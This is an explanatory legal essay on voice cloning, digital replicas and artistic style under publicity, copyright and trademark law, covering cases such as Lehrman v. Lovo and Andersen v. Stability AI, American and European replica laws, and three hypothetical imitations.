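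Both rulings protect singers whose voices are widely known. Waits had to be known to many people across a fairly large area, though he didn't have to be a superstar. An audiobook narrator with a few thousand listeners might not qualify.

### Identity without a name or face

*White v. Samsung* (1992) extended the idea of identity further. Samsung had run a printed advertisement showing a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, where Vanna White turned the letters. The caption referred to the longest-running game show of 2012. The advertisement did not use White's name, face or voice. The same appeals court held that the robot was not her "likeness" under the statute, but that a jury could find that Samsung had used her identity. The jury awarded her $403,000 in 1994.

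When the court declined to rehear the case, Judge Alex Kozinski objected that the ruling gave a celebrity control over anything that reminds people of her. His objection matters more now that anyone can generate a picture that reminds people of someone.

Free speech limits the right of publicity. Noonan wrote that a use with an "informative or cultural" purpose is immune, but one that merely exploits the person is not. California's Supreme Court set a more detailed test in 2001, in a case about T-shirts with a realistic drawing of the comedians the Three Stooges. A court asks whether the artist has transformed the likeness into something new or is essentially selling the likeness itself. The T-shirts failed the test. In 2003 the same court protected a comic book that had turned two real musicians into half-worm villains.

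In 2013 a federal appeals court held that a video game was not transformative because it showed college football players as realistically as possible, playing football. The same reasoning could apply to a voice or face clone, since its purpose is to be accurate. A film, song or documentary that contains the clone may still be protected as a whole. In 2018 a California court dismissed the actress Olivia de Havilland's suit over a television drama in which another actress played her.

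### Lehrman v. Lovo, claim by claim

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. According to their complaint, people working for Lovo, which sold an AI voice generator, hired them anonymously through the freelance marketplace Fiverr. When Lehrman asked what his recordings were for, the customer promised to use them only for internal, academic research. Sage's customer told her that hers were test scripts for radio ads and would not be heard externally. Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400.

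In 2023 the two actors heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice and learned that its makers had used a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo was offering clones of both actors' voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". It later confirmed that it had made them from the Fiverr recordings but said it had permission.

Lovo asked the court to dismiss the whole case. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether the conduct described would break the law. Judge J. Paul Oetken ruled on each claim in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* on 10 July 2025.

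| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues | The Fiverr messages limited what Lovo could do with the recordings |
| New York's publicity statute | Continues | A clone can count as a person's "voice" |
| New York's consumer protection law | Continues | Lovo sold customers commercial rights that it did not have |
| Copyright in Sage's recording, played to investors | Continues | Lovo used the actual recording beyond its licence |
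| Copyright, for training on the recordings | Dismissed, but the actors could amend it | The complaint never explained what training involves |
| Copyright, for the cloned voices | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not cover imitations of its sound |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The voices were the product, not a sign of who made it |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim |
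| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | The publicity statute takes their place |

The publicity claim is the most useful to other performers. Oetken rejected Lovo's argument that because New York amended its law in 2021 to cover digital replicas of dead people, the law must exclude replicas of the living. New York's highest court had already accepted in 2018 that a computer-generated figure could be a person's portrait, so the legislature had no need to add living people. He also held that Lovo couldn't defeat the claim by giving the clones invented names.

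New York allows one year to bring such a claim, and Lovo had publicised the voices well over a year before the suit. But the generator produced a new recording each time a customer used it, and Oetken thought this could plausibly restart the one-year period. Otherwise a company could wait out the limit and sell the clone indefinitely.

The trademark ruling shows why judges hesitate to give people broad control over a voice. Oetken imagined a new actor who happens to sound like Lehrman. Federal trademark law doesn't require intent, so if it protected Lehrman's voice in general, he might be able to sue the new actor just for speaking. Waits won his trademark claim because listeners thought he was endorsing Doritos, whereas Lovo's customers were buying the sound itself.

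Oetken wrote that Lovo's subscribers could also be liable under the same publicity statute, since they used the voices without the actors' written consent. The podcast's makers might argue that the statute does not cover their programme because it was a matter of public interest, but a company that used "Kyle Snow" to advertise shoes could not make that argument.

The actors filed an amended complaint three weeks later, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. Lovo again moved to dismiss, but the court never ruled on the motion. Lovo filed for liquidation on 27 May 2026, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026), and Oetken paused the case the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224. Lovo had advertised that it built its generator from thousands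 of voices. If only 1,000 actors shared all its assets, each would get about $245, far less than Lehrman's original fee. The 2025 ruling remains useful to other plaintiffs, but Lehrman and Sage may collect very little.

Larger developers face similar claims. David Greene, a former host on the American public radio network NPR, says that a voice in Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations, imitates his. Google has said that it hired a professional actor. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge rejected Google's early attempt to have the case dismissed. If Google's account is right, Greene's case resembles Midler's more than Lehrman's. He would probably have to show that his voice is widely known and that Google deliberately imitated it, rather than happening to choose an actor who sounds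 like him.

Book narrators and others have also sued Google and Meta over the use of their voices to develop AI. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported in August that both companies wanted the suits dismissed. The songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians have brought a proposed class action accusing the song generator Suno of exploiting musicians' identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. These claims are harder to make than Lehrman's if the product doesn't recognisably reproduce any one person.

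### Laws on digital replicas

A digital replica is a realistic computer-made version of a real person's voice or appearance. Several American states have passed laws aimed at replicas, partly because older laws often covered only advertising and sometimes left out voices.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, protects both a person's actual voice and simulations of it. Someone who makes a voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that it is unauthorised, can be liable even if they sell nothing. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract to them. The Act exempts uses protected by the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, including news, criticism and parody.

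Under the Act, a company can also be liable for distributing software whose primary purpose or function is producing a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. A site offering ready-made clones of country singers who never agreed would be an obvious target. The maker of a general voice generator could argue that its primary purpose is lawful because most customers clone their own voices or use licensed ones. That argument is weaker if the company knows that most customers clone voices without permission, or if it only asks them to tick a box before cloning a voice.

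California and New York protect performers partly through their contracts. Since January 2025, a clause that lets an employer use a digital replica in place of work the performer would have done in person can be unenforceable in both states if it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. These laws help an actor whose producer relies on a vague line in an old contract, but not someone whose voice a stranger cloned from an interview.

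Both states also protect the dead. For 70 years after a performer's death, California requires consent from the heirs or other rightholders before a film or recording uses a replica, with exceptions such as satire and documentary. New York's 2021 law covers performers for 40 years after death, and the state tightened its consent requirement in December 2025.

In July 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law on digital replicas. It wanted the law to protect everyone, famous or not, and to cover more than commercial uses. The law would make people liable for knowingly distributing an unauthorised replica but not for creating one. The Office also wanted people to be able to license the rights to their replicas but not sell them outright.

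As an example of what can happen when someone does sell, Oetken cites the explorer Jacques Cousteau, who assigned his intellectual property rights to the Cousteau Society. The Society later used trademark law to stop his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business. A young singer who signed away her voice could similarly be stopped from using it.

The NO FAKES Act follows much of the Office's advice. Members of both parties reintroduced it in April 2025, but it has not become law. It would create a national right over digital replicas that could last up to 70 years after death. Toolmakers would be liable for products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of particular people, a test similar to Tennessee's. Online platforms would have to remove replicas after a valid notice. The bill exempts news, commentary, satire and parody, but critics of this approach worry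 that platforms would remove lawful parodies too, because taking something down is cheaper than judging whether it is lawful.

### Denmark and Germany

In 2025 the Danish government proposed adding protection against deepfakes to the country's copyright act. People could object to realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice shared without their consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after their death. The proposal covers ordinary people as well as performers, and generally allows parody and satire.

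German courts can protect a person's voice under existing law. In August 2025 a Berlin court ruled for Manfred Lehmann, who dubs the actor Bruce Willis in German, against a YouTuber who had used an AI voice resembling Lehmann's in two videos. The videos mocked politicians and promoted the YouTuber's online shop. The YouTuber argued that he had bought the voice from a software provider and that the videos were satire. The court held that he had infringed Lehmann's right to his own voice, which is part of the German right of personality, and ordered him to pay €4,000 as the price of a licence, plus legal costs.

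The YouTuber was satirizing politicians, not Lehmann, so the satire did not explain why he needed Lehmann's voice. Buying the voice did not protect him either, because the software provider couldn't give permission that Lehmann had never given. As in New York, the person who published the imitation carried the risk.

### Why style is treated differently

American copyright protects the way an artist has expressed an idea in a particular work, but not ideas, methods or a general manner of working. The illustrator can therefore sue someone who copies her heron's outline, pose and feathers closely enough, but not someone who draws a different bird with the same loose ink lines. The boundary can be blurry. In 1987 a federal court in New York found that a film poster infringed a magazine cover by the artist Saul Steinberg, and it treated style as part of his expression. But the poster had also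 copied specific buildings and details.

Style also came up in the right of publicity cases. Frito-Lay argued that it had copied only Waits's style, which no singer can own. Waits's lawyer agreed that style was unprotected but said the company had copied his voice. The trial judge told the jury that people who knew Waits's voice had to believe he was singing, and that merely being reminded of him wasn't enough.

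Musicians soon tested that boundary. The guitarist Carlos Santana sued Miller Beer for hiring someone to imitate his playing of "Black Magic Woman" in a television commercial, and settled out of court, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The singer Chris Isaak then objected to a car commercial whose guitar part he said resembled his "Wicked Game". Fans can recognize a guitarist by tone as surely as by voice, but guitarists learn their tone, and others can learn it too.

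The Copyright Office decided, for now, not to recommend protecting style against AI. It took artists' complaints seriously but pointed out that copyright, trademark and consumer protection law already cover some of the harm, for example when a seller misleads buyers about who made a picture.

The best argument for protecting style is that the old rule, which left it unprotected, relied on imitation being slow, and generators have removed that limit. Supporters can also point to *White v. Samsung*. If an advertiser can use someone's identity by showing a robot in a wig, a picture that experts would attribute to one artist might also use that artist's identity.

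A second argument comes from *Midler*. Courts require proof that an imitation was deliberate, so they can protect voices without punishing people who happen to sound alike. When someone asks an AI to imitate an artist's style, deliberate imitation is easy to prove because the request contains the artist's name.

But artists also imitate each other deliberately to learn, so intent does not separate harmful copying from learning. Unlike a voice, which is tied to one body, a style usually belongs to a tradition. The illustrator learned some of her style from earlier bird artists, who might have a better claim to it than she does. If styles became property, companies would buy them, and an illustrator who left a publisher might have to stop drawing in her own style.

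A narrower right would probably serve artists better. It would stop companies from using a living artist's name to sell imitations of her work, but leave everyone free to use her style. Existing law provides some of this protection.

### Artists' names in Andersen v. Stability AI

The main American test of claims over artists' names is *Andersen v. Stability AI*. The illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in California in January 2023. Besides alleging copyright infringement, they claimed that the companies had violated their right of publicity, because users could type an artist's name and get pictures in that artist's style.

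Judge William Orrick dismissed the publicity claims in October 2023 because the complaint did not show that the companies had used the artists' names to advertise or sell their products. He let the artists amend the claims, but they dropped them and relied on trademark law against Midjourney.

The artists had better facts to support their claim that Midjourney falsely suggested they endorsed it. Its chief executive had posted a list of about 4,700 artists whose styles the product could produce, and the company had displayed pictures that users had made with artists' names in their prompts. In August 2024 Judge Orrick let that claim proceed, along with the main copyright claims and a claim that Midjourney imitated the distinctive look of the artists' work, known as trade dress.

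These rulings decided only that the claims could proceed, so Midjourney can still win. But they show that an artist has a weak claim if a generator merely responds to her name, and a much stronger one if the company lists her name, shows off imitations of her work or uses her in its marketing. She should save dated copies of any pages that do this as evidence, because the company can easily delete them.

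### Three imitations compared

Suppose three people are imitated without their consent. An advertiser clones a well-known singer's voice for a shoe commercial after she turned down the job. A greeting card company types an illustrator's name into an image generator and asks for a heron in her style. A comedian publishes a video, clearly labelled as a parody, in which an AI clone of a politician praises his own worst decisions.

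| | Singer's voice in a commercial | Illustrator's style, requested by name | Parody of a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of identity | Yes, if listeners recognise her | Doubtful, since buyers of the card never see her name | Yes |
| Defendant's advantage | Sells shoes | Saves the cost of a commission | Gains an audience |
| Injury | A lost fee and possibly her reputation | A lost commission, if she can prove it | Ridicule, which a politician generally has to accept |
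| Free-speech defence | Weak | Fairly strong | Very strong |
| Suing the user | Good prospects | Poor, unless the company uses her name to sell the card or copies one of her pictures | Poor, unless the video passes as real |
| Suing the toolmaker | Possible, depending on the tool and the state | Poor, unless it advertises with her name | Very poor |

The singer has a strong case against the advertiser and its agency, as Waits did. Her earlier refusal helps with damages. Her case against the toolmaker depends on what it did. If it sold a ready-made clone of her, it is in Lovo's position. If the advertiser uploaded her recordings to a general tool and falsely declared that it had permission, she would have to show that New York's statute covers the toolmaker, or that the tool's primary purpose meets Tennessee's test. She should probably sue the advertiser first, because its use is public and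 it's more likely to have money than a small start-up.

The card company's use of the illustrator's name is mostly invisible to her, because it typed the name privately and the cards don't mention her. She could argue that the developer uses her name for trade, since the name makes its product more valuable, but the publicity claims in *Andersen* failed to establish this. If the company advertised the cards as "in the style of" her, she could claim that it was using her name to sell them, and also that it was misleading buyers if they thought she had approved. If the heron closely resembles one of her drawings, she can sue for copyright infringement instead.

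A politician has little chance of stopping a parody. In 2024 Christopher Kohls published a video, labelled as parody, that used a cloned voice of presidential candidate Kamala Harris. California then passed two laws against deceptive election deepfakes, and Kohls challenged them. A federal judge struck both down in 2025, one because it violated the First Amendment. A politician has better prospects if the clone appears in a commercial for an unrelated product, or if viewers reasonably believe the invented words are real and the politician can prove defamation. In either case the claim is against the person who published the video rather than the toolmaker, because a tool that can imitate any voice has many lawful uses.

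Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act may also protect a site that hosts an imitation. It generally shields websites from liability for what their users post, but it does not apply to intellectual property claims. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the right of publicity counts as intellectual property. The court in Philadelphia has held that it can, while the court covering California limits the exception to federal rights. It is also unsettled whether Section 230 protects a company whose own model generated the imitation, since the company helped to make it.
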